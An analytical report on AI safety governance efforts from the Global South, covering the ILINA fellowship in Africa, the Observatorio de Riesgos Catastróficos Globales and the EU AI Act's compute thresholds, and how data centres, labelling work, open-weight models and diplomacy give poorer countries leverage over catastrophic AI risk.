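ILINA's research interests have also changed. Open Philanthropy's grant notice described a fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism, and in 2024 fellows could still work on animal welfare. The website now describes the programme's purpose only in terms of AI safety. ILINA's lists of AI governance project topics for applicants in 2025 and 2026 show a further shift.

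The ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* invited work on six broad questions. Two were about the Global South: how to make its governments more concerned about existential risks from highly capable AI, and how those governments and their people could push AI development towards safety. Another was about preventing the use of advanced AI for large-scale biological attacks. The rest covered existing legal standards, a collection of ideas by the UK-based researcher Markus Anderljung, and any other strong project on preventing a catastrophe.

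The 2025 list also defined the Global South, excluding China and the "Asian Tigers" (Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan), although Abungu had included Singapore in his 2023 paper.

The ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)*, the list for the fifth cohort, has seven areas:

- African AI policymaking, including how to turn test results and data on AI's effects in African countries into recommendations
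- how European Union AI law affects the Global South, and how countries that borrow from it should adapt it
- legal protection for whistleblowers who report AI dangers
- tests of how people could misuse AI, for example for manipulation, surveillance, or biological and chemical harm
- threats specific to the Global South that would not exist without the most advanced AI
- the law and regulation of AI agents
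- how existing legal doctrines, such as liability, apply to large-scale harm from AI

In its 2025 list, ILINA assumed that governments were not worried enough and included the question of how to change their minds. By the fifth cohort, it was describing African policymakers as increasingly aware that they needed AI policy, and wanted fellows to help them write it in line with AI safety. The general question about levers is no longer listed, but fellows can study a narrower version under the topic of EU law, which is how poorer countries might shape that law's effects to suit their own goals. Biological misuse is now one of several kinds of misuse that fellows can test for.

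The word "existential" appears in three of the six questions for 2025 and nowhere in the later list. The later list still covers catastrophe, for example in the question of how whistleblower law should treat unlikely but very severe disasters. But it also includes surveillance, censorship and failures in healthcare, which are much closer to the topics of public debate in Africa.

ILINA does not explain the change in either document. One plausible reason is that African governments had begun to write AI policy, which increased demand for advice. Another is that a law graduate with a few hundred hours can compare Kenya's whistleblower law with another country's, but would find it much harder to discover what makes a president worry about extinction. The organisers may also have changed their minds about which risks matter, or they may have the same worries and have found a more acceptable way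 to describe them.

### Where alumni go

Sumaya Nur Adan, another author of the 2023 paper, has the best-documented career of the people associated with ILINA. She studied law at Strathmore, where Abungu taught, and took a master's degree in the ethics of AI at Cambridge. She campaigned at the United Nations for rules on autonomous weapons and studied ways to share AI's benefits between countries as a summer fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI. She then advised the British government in its Central AI Risk Function, which assesses dangers from AI, and is now a research affiliate at Oxford, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Sumaya Nur Adan*.

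That profile doesn't mention ILINA, so it is hard to say how much the programme helped her. Cambridge and the summer fellowship may have mattered more to the British government. She might have had a similar career without ILINA, given her law degree and work at the United Nations.

Less is known about the others. In its 2024 call, ILINA said alumni had gone on to the Centre for the Governance of AI's research fellowship, the AI Futures Fellowship and a training programme run by Animal Advocacy Africa. All three offer further training rather than permanent jobs. Abungu advised the AI Futures Fellowship, so his contacts may partly explain why an alum got a place there. He said in the Manifund appeal that ILINA had helped Africans into leading AI governance organisations, but gave no names or numbers.

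No published figures seem to show how many alumni work in Africa, Britain or elsewhere. Job titles are a poor guide to location, because a research affiliate at Oxford may live in another country, and someone at a British organisation may work remotely from Nairobi.

### Is a job in Britain a success or a loss?

The case for calling it a success is stronger in this field than in medicine. When a Kenyan doctor moves to London, her patients in Kenya lose her care. A researcher who helps the British government prevent an AI catastrophe protects Kenyans too, and Britain has more influence than Kenya over the companies that build the most capable models. Researchers who move can also take their concerns with them, as Adan did. She still works on how poorer countries could gain access to AI.

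A graduate who turns down a post in London might not find one in AI policy in Nairobi, and could end up in commercial law. People who leave can also help from abroad or return later. Abungu has run ILINA while studying in Cambridge, where he is well placed to meet donors and mentors.

The main reason to see a loss comes from Wiaterek and colleagues, who argue that Africa must build "sovereign expert capacity" to deal with AI risks itself and to take a larger part in international governance. An adviser in Whitehall can't provide that capacity for Kenya. Her duty is to the British government, whose interests sometimes differ from Kenya's, for example over how much access to powerful AI other countries should get. She also can't speak for Africa at an international meeting the way Chege could as a member of an African organisation.

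Defenders of emigration sometimes reply that the prospect of a job abroad encourages more people to train, so a country may end up with more experts even after some leave. Economists have found something like this among nurses in the Philippines, where nursing schools could expand by charging fees. ILINA instead depends on donors to fund its places, so more applicants would let it choose better fellows but would not by themselves increase the number it trains.

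Donors may also encourage emigration without meaning to. Abungu's appeal cited posts at leading AI governance organisations as evidence that ILINA works, and most of those organisations are in Britain and the United States. If donors reward such placements, a programme has a reason to prepare its fellows for jobs abroad. The Cape Town fellowship is partly an attempt to create an alternative. Its organisers named ILINA as a partner in coordinating African responses to AI risk in Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. But the fellowship funds only three months of research, and fellows who want to stay will need permanent posts at African universities, ministries or groups like ILINA.

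The answer also depends on ILINA's aims. In 2024 it said it wanted to find talented Africans to work on large, neglected global problems, and by that standard Adan's post in the British government was a success. Two years later it was asking fellows to guide African policymakers. Fellows can do that from Oxford, but keeping up with a parliament in Nairobi or Abuja is harder from there, and a minister may well prefer an adviser who lives under the same laws.

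## The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales and the EU AI Act

The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) was founded in February 2023 to advise governments, mainly in Spanish-speaking countries, whereas ILINA mostly trains people who may later advise governments. Its staff work on AI, pandemics, and how countries would feed themselves if a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption blocked much of the sunlight. By its own count, ORCG produced four reports and four academic articles in its first nine months.

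The group was new but had useful contacts. One of its senior people was Jaime Sevilla, who directs Epoch AI, a leading source of public estimates of how much compute AI developers use. Compute use became central to the group's work on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence.

### Why Spain mattered

The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then had to agree on a text in three-way talks with the Commission, called trilogues. The Council presidency rotates among the governments every six months, and the government that holds it drafts compromises and negotiates with Parliament on behalf of the others. Spain held the presidency in the second half of 2023, when the talks ended.

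Spain was also preparing the first "regulatory sandbox" for the Act, a test programme in which companies try out the rules with officials' help before the law applies. ORCG saw both roles as ways to influence the law. It also expected European rules to spread, because companies that want to sell in Europe may find it easier to follow them everywhere.

Spain's position gave ORCG an opportunity, but in spring 2023 the group was running out of money and finding Spanish officials harder to reach than in its earlier projects.

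### The report on Spain

The group published its first large study of the Act in June 2023, under its original name, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management in Spain* made nine recommendations, mostly for the Spanish authorities that would apply the law.

The first was to use training compute, the number of calculations a computer performs to train a model, to find the models that needed the most attention. The group proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which it believed only OpenAI's GPT-4 had passed. Developers of models above the threshold would have to accept independent audits and "red teaming", in which testers look for weaknesses as an attacker would. They would also have to register each model at least three months before selling it in the EU.

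The adopted Act has the same threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, though a developer can argue that its model is an exception. The timing rule is different, as a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. This deadline is tied to training rather than sale, so the notice could come earlier or later than the group wanted.

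Several other recommendations had mixed results:

- The group wanted the law to cover foundation models, meaning models that others can build many applications on. The Act covers them under the name "general-purpose AI models", and Parliament had already backed rules for them.
- It wanted authorities to pool anonymised reports of accidents and foreseeable risks in a database. The Act makes developers report serious incidents but doesn't create such a database.
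- It wanted the original developer of a system to stay liable after another company changed its purpose. Under the Act, the company that makes such a change to a high-risk system generally takes over the provider's duties, and the original developer has to cooperate with it.

Many of the ideas came from the field's existing centres. The three-month period, for example, came from an interview with Markus Anderljung, whose ideas ILINA later offered its fellows as project topics. The group itself adapted these ideas to Spain. It worked out which tasks should go to the new Spanish AI supervision agency and which to the national cybersecurity institute, and suggested stricter conditions for using Europe's public supercomputers, one of which is in Barcelona.

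### The papers for the final negotiations

On 17 October 2023 the Spanish presidency circulated a plan for stricter rules on more powerful models, according to Euractiv's *EU countries headed to tiered approach on foundation models amid broader compromise* (2023). According to European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), all foundation models would face some transparency rules, and "very capable" ones would face more. The plan also had a further category for general-purpose systems with very many users.

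That month, Guillem Bas of ORCG wrote *RCG Position Paper* (Bas, 2023) for the negotiators, making six recommendations and drafting a clause for each. The table compares the recommendations with the adopted Act.

| Bas's recommendation | The adopted Act |
|---|---|
| Define a class of frontier models, at first by training compute, starting at 10²⁴ FLOP | Defines a class of models with systemic risk and presumes that models above 10²⁵ FLOP belong to it |
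| Have independent experts evaluate these models | Requires evaluations, including adversarial tests, but lets developers do them |
| Assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life | Requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| Keep control over access, monitor use and prepare for incidents | Requires incident reports and cybersecurity, but no general control over access |
| Set up an AI Office as an independent body | Places the AI Office inside the Commission |
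| Give open-source frontier models no exemption | Gives open-source models with systemic risk no exemption |

Bas got most of what he wanted on open-source models and risk management, and about half on thresholds and evaluations. His threshold was a tenth of the group's in June, and he counted seven models above it.

Bas explained the lower figure in a second paper, *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, probably from November. He noted that developers can make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools or more training, so regulators should set the threshold cautiously. But a threshold of 10²³ would also have covered about twenty less risky models, including BLOOM, an open model whose makers probably could not have afforded the extra duties.

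The same paper describes two ways to estimate training compute. One uses the model's design to count the calculations needed each time data passes through it. The other multiplies the chips' combined top speed by the share of that speed they reach, usually 30 to 40 per cent, and by the training time. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed, would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and about three days to reach 10²⁴. Auditors could check a company's figure against its budget and computer logs.

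Compute is an imperfect measure of danger. A small model built to design drugs could help someone make a poison, and better algorithms let developers get the same performance with less compute. Bas cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance in language modelling halves every 5 to 13 months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP using a tenth of the compute after 17 to 43 months.

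Bas therefore wanted to keep the number out of the law and have the Commission set and update it. The negotiators wrote the number into the Act, but the Commission can change it without a new law, a power that *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) also discusses. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its performance or number of users. Bas had suggested that both could be added later, but he advised against using performance tests straight away because developers could train a model to do badly on them.

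### Did the group influence the law?

In its *Retrospective of our contribution to the EU AI Act*, from early 2024, ORCG makes the fairly modest claim that it "contributed with information" to a formula that ties developers' duties to criteria such as training compute. It supports this with a selection of its papers.

The position paper probably did not give Spain the idea of stricter rules for more powerful models. It cites an article published on 11 October, so it came out at most six days before the presidency's plan, and perhaps after it. Bas credited earlier proposals by Nicolas Moës and Frank Ryan and by Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament. The June report came early enough to have had an influence, but it was mainly about how Spain should apply the Act.

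Many others wanted similar provisions:

- Parliament's draft already required developers to document their training compute and asked an AI Office to issue guidance on what counts as a large training run.
- The Future Society, a think tank that works on AI governance, argued for a strong AI Office, and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, wrote its own position paper for the same negotiations.
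- The Commission proposed two tiers of rules, according to Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre that compared the parties' positions.
- The United States introduced a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in an executive order on 30 October.

*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, traces the final rules to Parliament's position, the Council's approach and earlier EU laws on digital services and markets. Parliament and the Council could have taken ideas from outside advisers, but the analysis doesn't show which advisers mattered.

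The match with the June figure of 10²⁵ is also weak evidence. Regulators who want a threshold that is a power of ten have few realistic choices, and by the end of the negotiations ORCG was recommending a different threshold. The adoption of the group's more unusual requests would have been better evidence, but its request for three months' notice before sale did not become law. Spain did not adopt all the group's advice either. Bas wanted an independent agency, but the presidency's November proposal, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), gave the Commission sole power to enforce some of the rules.

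Technical advice may have mattered less than bargaining between governments. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reported that an agreement had seemed close after the trilogue on 24 October, but France, Germany and Italy then held out for self-regulation with minimal requirements. The presidency was still adjusting its text just before ambassadors met on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise on foundation models*. Companies were lobbying too; Google (2023) called compute thresholds unsuitable and wanted a code of practice for the most advanced models.

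Government files may hold better evidence. Google's paper is public because Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, put it online. ORCG's claim would have more support if Spanish officials had attached one of Bas's papers to an email about the threshold, or changed a draft soon after meeting him. Interviews with the drafters would also help, although people may remember advice as more or less important than it was. Even if officials had copied a clause, they might have written something similar without it.

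ORCG may well have helped some officials understand compute thresholds, which were new to most of them. But many better-known organisations wanted the same rule, so the Act would probably have contained a similar one without ORCG.

### The code of practice and the AI Risk Explorer

The Act only outlines the duties of general-purpose model developers. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can comply. Independent experts led the drafting, with about a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society. ORCG took part in several of the working groups, with support from Longview Philanthropy.

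The code's safety chapter concentrates on four dangers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists them as cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The chapter also goes further than the Act on independent testing. Developers who sign it agree to have outside experts evaluate their models, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed or they can't find a qualified evaluator. Bas had asked for outside evaluation in 2023, but the code had so many participants that any one group's influence on it is even harder to identify than on the Act.

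In 2024 ORCG also designed the AI Risk Explorer, a website meant to give policymakers and researchers in any country selected information about how AI could cause serious harm. It could help a ministry that has no specialists, but no one could judge whether it improves policy without knowing who uses it and for what decisions.

### Funding and the 2025 appeal

Open Philanthropy gave ORCG $110,000 for AI policy research and science diplomacy in the EU and Latin America. It later recommended $212,510 over two years for the AI Risk Explorer. Good Ventures' *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales — AI Risk Explorer* dates that grant to October 2024. Together with an undisclosed amount from Longview, these grants gave ORCG enough money for its AI work through 2025.

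The rest of its work was in trouble. In April 2025 ORCG appealed for at least $55,000 within a month and said it might otherwise end all its projects outside AI. It offered donors three:

- helping Spain, Colombia, Chile and Costa Rica to prepare for new kinds of severe risk ($60,000 to $250,000)
- persuading Brazil to plan for food shortages after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war ($50,000 to $85,000)
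- training people in Mexico to prevent and detect biological threats ($38,000 to $78,000)

Even at their lowest budgets, the three projects would have cost $148,000, so the minimum target would have covered either the Brazilian or the Mexican project, but not both. The grant for the AI Risk Explorer alone was almost four times the target.

It is unclear whether ORCG reached the target or which of the projects went ahead. The grant for the AI Risk Explorer was due to last until about October 2026, so the site would now need new funding to continue on the same scale. The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the threshold is still 10²⁵ FLOP.

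### Results in Latin America

ORCG's most specific result with a Latin American government was in Argentina. It helped with the country's national plan for reducing disaster risk in 2024–2030 and says that a technical commission included its chapter on extreme food catastrophes in a working manual. This is a much smaller achievement than a provision in EU law, and the chapter doesn't oblige anyone to act. But it is easier to attribute to ORCG, because few other organisations were asking Argentina to prepare for a nuclear winter.

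The group also worked with the regional offices of United Nations bodies on disaster risk and economic development. In 2024 it surveyed biosafety professionals in nine countries and published a new edition of its report on Latin America and global catastrophic risks, with a foreword by former Mexican president Ernesto Zedillo. It said it was trying to get its advice on food into the plans of several South American governments. ORCG's *Latin America and the Management of Global Catastrophic Risks* calls the region's efforts to manage these risks "still limited".

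The group has published research on AI in Latin America, including an article on the region's importance for AI governance and a review of its new regulations, but has not reported a change in any government's AI policy there. Brazil would have been an obvious place to try, because its Senate was working on an AI bill at about the same time as the EU negotiations and passed it in December 2024. However, the project ORCG later proposed for Brazil was about food.

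Funding probably explains part of this. Donors paid for work on the code of practice and a website for readers worldwide, while projects with Latin American governments ran short of money. It also mattered that the European negotiations had a fixed timetable and a clear set of people to persuade. A group that wants Colombia to prepare for AI risks may first have to convince officials that the subject deserves their time.

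The case is therefore weak evidence that researchers from the Global South can shape rules on advanced AI. ORCG's opportunity came from Spain, a rich country with a vote on EU law, and its AI proposals drew heavily on research from Britain and the United States. A group in Bogotá could have written the same papers, but Colombia's government would not have been chairing the talks. Brazil and South Africa have since chaired the G20, a forum of large economies, but G20 declarations don't bind companies as EU law does.

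European rules could still affect Latin America if governments there copy them, and ORCG's review found that foreign laws were already influencing regulation in the region. But a copied compute threshold would apply mostly to foreign developers, who could do without Chile's market more easily than Europe's.

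## Can countries without leading AI companies affect catastrophic risk?

ORCG had a chance to influence the AI Act because Spain had a vote on it. In their 2023 paper, Abungu and colleagues argued that some countries in the Global South have their own influence over catastrophic risk, although no leading AI company has its headquarters there. They made four claims about these "apparent bystanders". Developers could train highly capable AI in these countries' data centres, and already use workers there for human feedback. Local programmers could turn open-weight models into more dangerous ones. These countries' governments have also helped shape international rules before, and could do the same for rules on AI.

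Saying that a country matters to catastrophic risk is a weaker claim than saying its government can reduce that risk. India would matter if a company trained a dangerous model in Mumbai, but the Indian government has leverage only if its decisions could lower the chance that such a model is trained. If the company would move the work to another country, India's rules would mainly change where the danger arises.

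### Data centres and supercomputers

The claim about data centres depends on the scaling hypothesis, the idea that developers can build highly capable AI mainly by using more compute and data. If this is true, someone could build such AI in any country with enough compute.

Abungu and colleagues took India as their main example. Its government had built 18 supercomputers, the best of which, AIRAWAT, ranked 75th in the world in 2023. Nvidia and the Indian conglomerate Reliance were planning something more powerful. Abungu and colleagues expected national pride to encourage such projects, and thought India was unlikely to lose access to the best chips.

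AIRAWAT itself was far too slow. It and an older machine linked to it had a combined advertised peak of 410 quadrillion calculations a second for AI work. At 40 per cent of that speed, they would take almost two years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Amazon's site at New Carlisle in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has as much computing power as 818,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. At 40 per cent of its peak speed, it would take about eight and a half hours if every chip worked on one model.

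Developers can also rent computing power in someone else's data centre. Models don't have to be trained near their users, so companies can in principle train them wherever land and power are cheap. The 2023 paper predicted that governments eager for investment would offer land and tax breaks, and that data-protection laws might oblige companies to train some models inside large countries such as India. It used 10 megawatts (MW) as the minimum for a site that could train the most capable models, and suggested that data centres in South Africa and Singapore already met it. Part of its evidence was the size of the solar farms that supply those data centres, which is an unreliable guide to the data centres' own capacity.

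That minimum is now badly out of date. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 MW for its computers, followed by Colossus 2 in Memphis with 946 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. Another Epoch list gives a figure of 1,246 MW for Colossus 2, which would put it first. Epoch works from satellite images and permits, and expects about one estimate in five to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. It also found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. By comparison, Clifford Chance's *Latin America's digital infrastructure revolution* (2025) put the combined capacity of all the data centres in Querétaro, Mexico's main cluster, at a little over 160 MW.

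The five largest sites that Epoch expects by 2028 are all in the United States as well. Only 32 countries host data centres suited to advanced AI, according to Oxford research cited in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. India has at least five such centres, while Africa and South America have almost none.

Ownership is even more concentrated than location. American and Chinese companies operate over 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

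The best evidence that countries without leading AI companies can affect catastrophic risk now comes from Southeast Asia, not India. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in the region's data centres, where they could use Nvidia chips that American rules kept out of China. Both foreign sites that Epoch AI names in its overview are in the Malaysian state of Johor. Malaysia's government has some control over this trade, and since July 2025 it has required companies to get permits to re-export American AI chips.

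More sites may follow. The table lists the gigawatt-scale projects (1 GW is 1,000 MW) that companies and governments had announced outside the United States, China and Europe, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*.

| Country | Announced projects | Total capacity |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 1 | 5 GW |
| India | 3 | 5 GW |
| South Korea | 2 | 4 GW |
| Canada | 2 | 3.6 GW |
| Saudi Arabia | 3 | 3.5 GW |
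| Brazil | 2 | 2.5 GW |

Some of these announced sites may never open. Under the same forecast, all countries outside the United States, China and Europe will together have about 11 per cent of the world's AI compute by the end of the decade. If they share it in line with the announcements, India and Brazil together would have less than 4 per cent. That would still be enough to train a very capable model, since a single gigawatt site is among the largest in the world today.

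Some of the paper's reasons for expecting this growth now look weaker. *The Compute Coalition*, from the think tank Carnegie Endowment, argues that tax breaks matter less than how soon a site can get electricity. A one-year delay would cost a 100 MW American data centre more than $500 million over its life, so companies should be willing to pay double the American price for power if that lets them open a year earlier. Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the most competitive locations. Laws that keep data inside a country may also be harder to pass than the authors expected. *AI governance rules are being written without you*, an opinion article from IAPP, argues that diplomatic pressure is narrowing Latin American governments' choices on data protection.

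Access to chips has continued, but only because Washington allowed it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped imports of advanced chips by most countries, including India and Singapore, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026), another opinion article, describes access to chips and data centres as a means of diplomatic pressure and coercion. A country that depends on American chips might find it hard to impose safety rules that Washington opposes.

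Abungu and colleagues suggested several rules for host countries. Anyone who wanted to use a government supercomputer such as AIRAWAT would have to report large training runs, and pause them if the model showed both significant abilities and signs of misalignment. Private operators would also have to report large runs and check who their customers were. Governments could inspect data centres at random and set heavy penalties for companies that failed to report. They accepted that American law would remain the main way to control American companies, and saw these measures as a supplement.

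A host government's bargaining power depends partly on timing. Before construction, a company that dislikes the rules can choose another country. Once it has paid for buildings and power lines, it can't move them, and the government can ask for more. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon, writing about foreign investment, called this the "obsolescing bargain". It only partly fits data centres, because chips make up much of the cost and go out of date within a few years, and a company can move its next training run elsewhere. But when sites with enough power are scarce worldwide, even a few months without one would be costly.

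### Workers who give human feedback

RLHF has three stages. Developers first train a base model on a large amount of text. People then compare several of its answers to the same question, and developers use their choices to train a preference model to predict which answers people will like. Finally, developers train the base model to give answers that the preference model scores highly.

Workers in poorer countries have done some of the work of comparing AI outputs. Abungu and colleagues reported that OpenAI found the 40 labellers for one important study through Upwork and Scale AI, which recruit worldwide. They described the labellers' nationalities as unclear, but OpenAI surveyed 19 of them, and 22 per cent called themselves Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American. Anthropic used workers in the United States for much of a similar study.

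The paper's best-known example is the contractor Sama, which paid labellers in Kenya about $13 to $16 a day. This example fits less well, because the workers Sama hired for OpenAI mostly labelled violent and abusive text to train a filter to detect it. Their work helped make ChatGPT ready for release, but it was not RLHF.

The authors proposed that these countries raise the minimum wage for data labelling, require psychological support for workers, and tax the industry more heavily. Each measure would make RLHF more expensive, and so raise the cost of building highly capable AI. Governments might not want to lose the business, so the authors suggested that donors and lenders could make aid or loans conditional on these measures. They conceded that leading companies might be rich enough to pay the extra cost, in which case the proposals could seem "anodyne".

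The companies can almost certainly afford to pay labellers more. Suppose a developer employs 10,000 labellers at $15 a day for 250 days a year. Doubling their wages would add $37.5 million to its costs, or less than 4 per cent of a $1 billion training run. The price of the labelling itself might not rise much either. *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour, while the workers took home less than $2. Sama could have doubled their pay and covered the whole increase by raising its price about 16 per cent.

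Labelling is also much easier to move than a data centre. In March 2024 Remotasks, a platform owned by Scale AI, shut out workers in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan at short notice. Kenya's government seems to have drawn the opposite lesson from the paper's, since in 2024 it backed a bill to protect foreign technology companies from lawsuits by their Kenyan contractors' employees. Countries could avoid undercutting each other by raising wages together, but the group would need to include the Philippines, India, Kenya and probably Venezuela, and keep out new competitors.

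Developers can also replace some of the workers with software. The 2023 paper noted that Anthropic was already using AI feedback to make its models less harmful, alongside human feedback to make them more helpful, but it expected people to keep a major role in whatever method came next. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason without human comparisons by practising on maths and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. People were still needed for the finished version, R1, because DeepSeek used a model of human preferences in training it to be more helpful and less harmful.

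Much of the paid work that remains needs specialists. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to train and test models, said in 2025 that it paid them over $85 an hour on average. A higher minimum wage in Nairobi won't deter a developer who pays that much. India and Kenya also have specialists, but to use them as leverage, their governments would have to rely on well-paid people who can work for anyone.

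Even if the policy worked as intended, it could also make models less safe. Developers use RLHF partly as a safety measure, to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. If it became expensive, a company in a hurry might do less of it and release a model that is just as capable but behaves worse. The paper assumes that companies would not want to release severely misaligned models, but a company can misjudge how well its model behaves. Better pay and psychological support for labellers are worthwhile for the workers' sake, as the paper also says, and that is a stronger reason for them than catastrophic risk.

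### Changing open-weight models

Fine-tuning means training a model further on new examples. Abungu and colleagues focused mainly on imitation, in which developers fine-tune a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Their first example was Vicuna, a version of Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned on 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT. When researchers used GPT-4 to grade the answers, it rated Vicuna's at 92 per cent of the quality of ChatGPT's overall, and as good or better on 45 per cent of questions.

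Those results overstated Vicuna's abilities. The paper acknowledged that in more careful tests, models trained to imitate ChatGPT had picked up its confident style but little of its knowledge. It gave more weight to Orca, a Microsoft model that did better and had learned from a stronger model's explanations as well as its answers. From this, the paper inferred that if someone published a highly capable model, others could make an equally powerful version with worse goals.

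Someone who wants to misuse a published model can download it and remove its safeguards, without needing to imitate it. In 2023 a team led by Pranav Gade did this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 and kept its general abilities. Imitation matters more to companies trying to catch up with a closed model. In 2025 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, but DeepSeek had far more computing power than most developers in India or Singapore.

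The danger depends on how good the published models are. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, as measured by an index of many tests. Its estimate from a year earlier, which used a different method, was about one year. Newer models may have changed the gap, and a model can match another on tests but do worse at long or unusual tasks. But if the lag is close to three months, governments have little time between learning that a closed model is dangerous and facing an open one with similar abilities.

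The main publishers of open-weight models have changed since the paper came out. Its main example was Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it published. By then, Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek were releasing many of the best open-weight models. Their decisions, and the Chinese government's, now affect this risk more than anything that happens in Singapore or Delhi.

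To show that some countries had the necessary skills, the paper cited an index that ranked Singapore third in the world for AI overall and India second for talent. South Africa came 55th, Nigeria 60th and Kenya last at 62nd. This evidence adds little to the argument, because if anyone can strip a model's safeguards for $200, people in any country can do it, including Nigeria and Kenya. The easier the work becomes, the less a country's ranking matters and the less any single government can do to stop it.

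The paper's proposals would be easier to apply to honest developers than to malicious ones. Anyone who fine-tuned the most advanced open models would have to assess the risks and report them to a government agency. A fine-tuned model as capable as the original would need built-in monitoring and a controlled release, and official approval if the risks looked severe or very uncertain. The authors admitted that most governments in the Global South lack strong enough agencies. They thought India and Singapore could build them, as both have done for tax collection.

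Such rules could still prevent accidents, and India's would affect more AI projects than most countries' would. Indian software developers contributed 24.2 per cent of AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to a Stanford index the authors cited, compared with 17.3 per cent for the EU and Britain and 14 per cent for the United States. Habits that Indian law encouraged would therefore spread through a large part of the world's open-source work. But a person who intends harm would ignore the agency, and the only reliable way to stop them is for the original developer not to publish the model.

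That might hurt African researchers, whose access to published models was the subject of ILINA's essay for Brookings. A researcher in Nairobi who has a model's weights can examine how it works and retrain it, which nobody outside the company can do with a closed model. But the largest open models are expensive to run. R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs a server with several high-end chips, so publishing the weights doesn't put researchers in Nairobi on equal terms with those in San Francisco. If governments did restrict the most dangerous models, developers could give selected researchers supervised access, though African groups with few contacts might again struggle to be chosen.

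### Climate, medicines and the rules for AI

The last claim is that these countries can have influence through diplomacy. Abungu and colleagues pointed out that poorer countries have often changed how international institutions work. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, got the UN's trade and development conference to make decisions by consensus, and non-aligned countries pressed for fairer reviews of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Abungu and colleagues thought these countries had most influence when they shared a story about who caused a problem, who suffers from it and what should happen next.

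Their climate example is India at the 2015 Paris talks. India was the world's third-largest emitter of carbon dioxide and relied heavily on coal. Its prime minister, Narendra Modi, argued that rich countries had caused most of the warming and had the most room to cut emissions, so poorer countries should get to use what was left of the carbon budget for growth. The final agreement says developed countries should lead with absolute emissions cuts across their economies, and encourages developing countries to move towards such cuts over time.

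India's part in this was probably smaller than the paper suggests. Countries had already accepted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" in 1992, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets only for richer countries. Under the Paris Agreement, every country submits a plan, so India was defending part of an older and more favourable arrangement. The United States also got "shall" changed to "should" in the same clause in the last hours of the talks, because a binding duty might have needed the Senate's approval.

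The other example is about TRIPS, a 1994 World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement that required members to protect patents, including those on medicines, for at least 20 years. As HIV spread, South Africa and others argued that public health mattered more than patents. African countries and allies including Brazil and India asked for a special meeting in June 2001. That November, at Doha, WTO members declared that governments could decide for themselves when to grant compulsory licences, which let another company make a patented product without the owner's consent. In 2003 they also allowed countries without drug factories to import medicines made under such licences.

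Besides a persuasive story, these countries had Indian companies that could make the drugs and support from campaigners in rich countries. In 2001 one of those companies, Cipla, offered a year's HIV treatment for about $350, when the patented versions had cost over $10,000. The legal victory achieved less for countries without drug factories. Only Rwanda has used the 2003 import rule, to buy medicines from Canada.

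| | Climate, 2015 | Medicines, 2001 | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developing countries controlled | A large and growing share of emissions | Factories that could make the drugs | Some sites and large markets, but few leading models |
| How countries made the rules | Consensus under a UN treaty | Consensus at the WTO | Mostly national laws and company policies, with no global treaty |
| What developing countries wanted | Lighter duties than rich countries | Exceptions to patents | Access to AI, protection from harm, or both |

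A few companies in the United States and China could cause an AI catastrophe, or agree on how to avoid one, without India doing anything. By contrast, no plan to limit global warming can work without India, because its emissions cause part of the harm. A government also cannot copy the Doha approach by licensing a local firm to make a frontier model, because the firm would lack the chips and the trained parameters. AI would resemble climate change much more closely if countries negotiated a global AI treaty by consensus.

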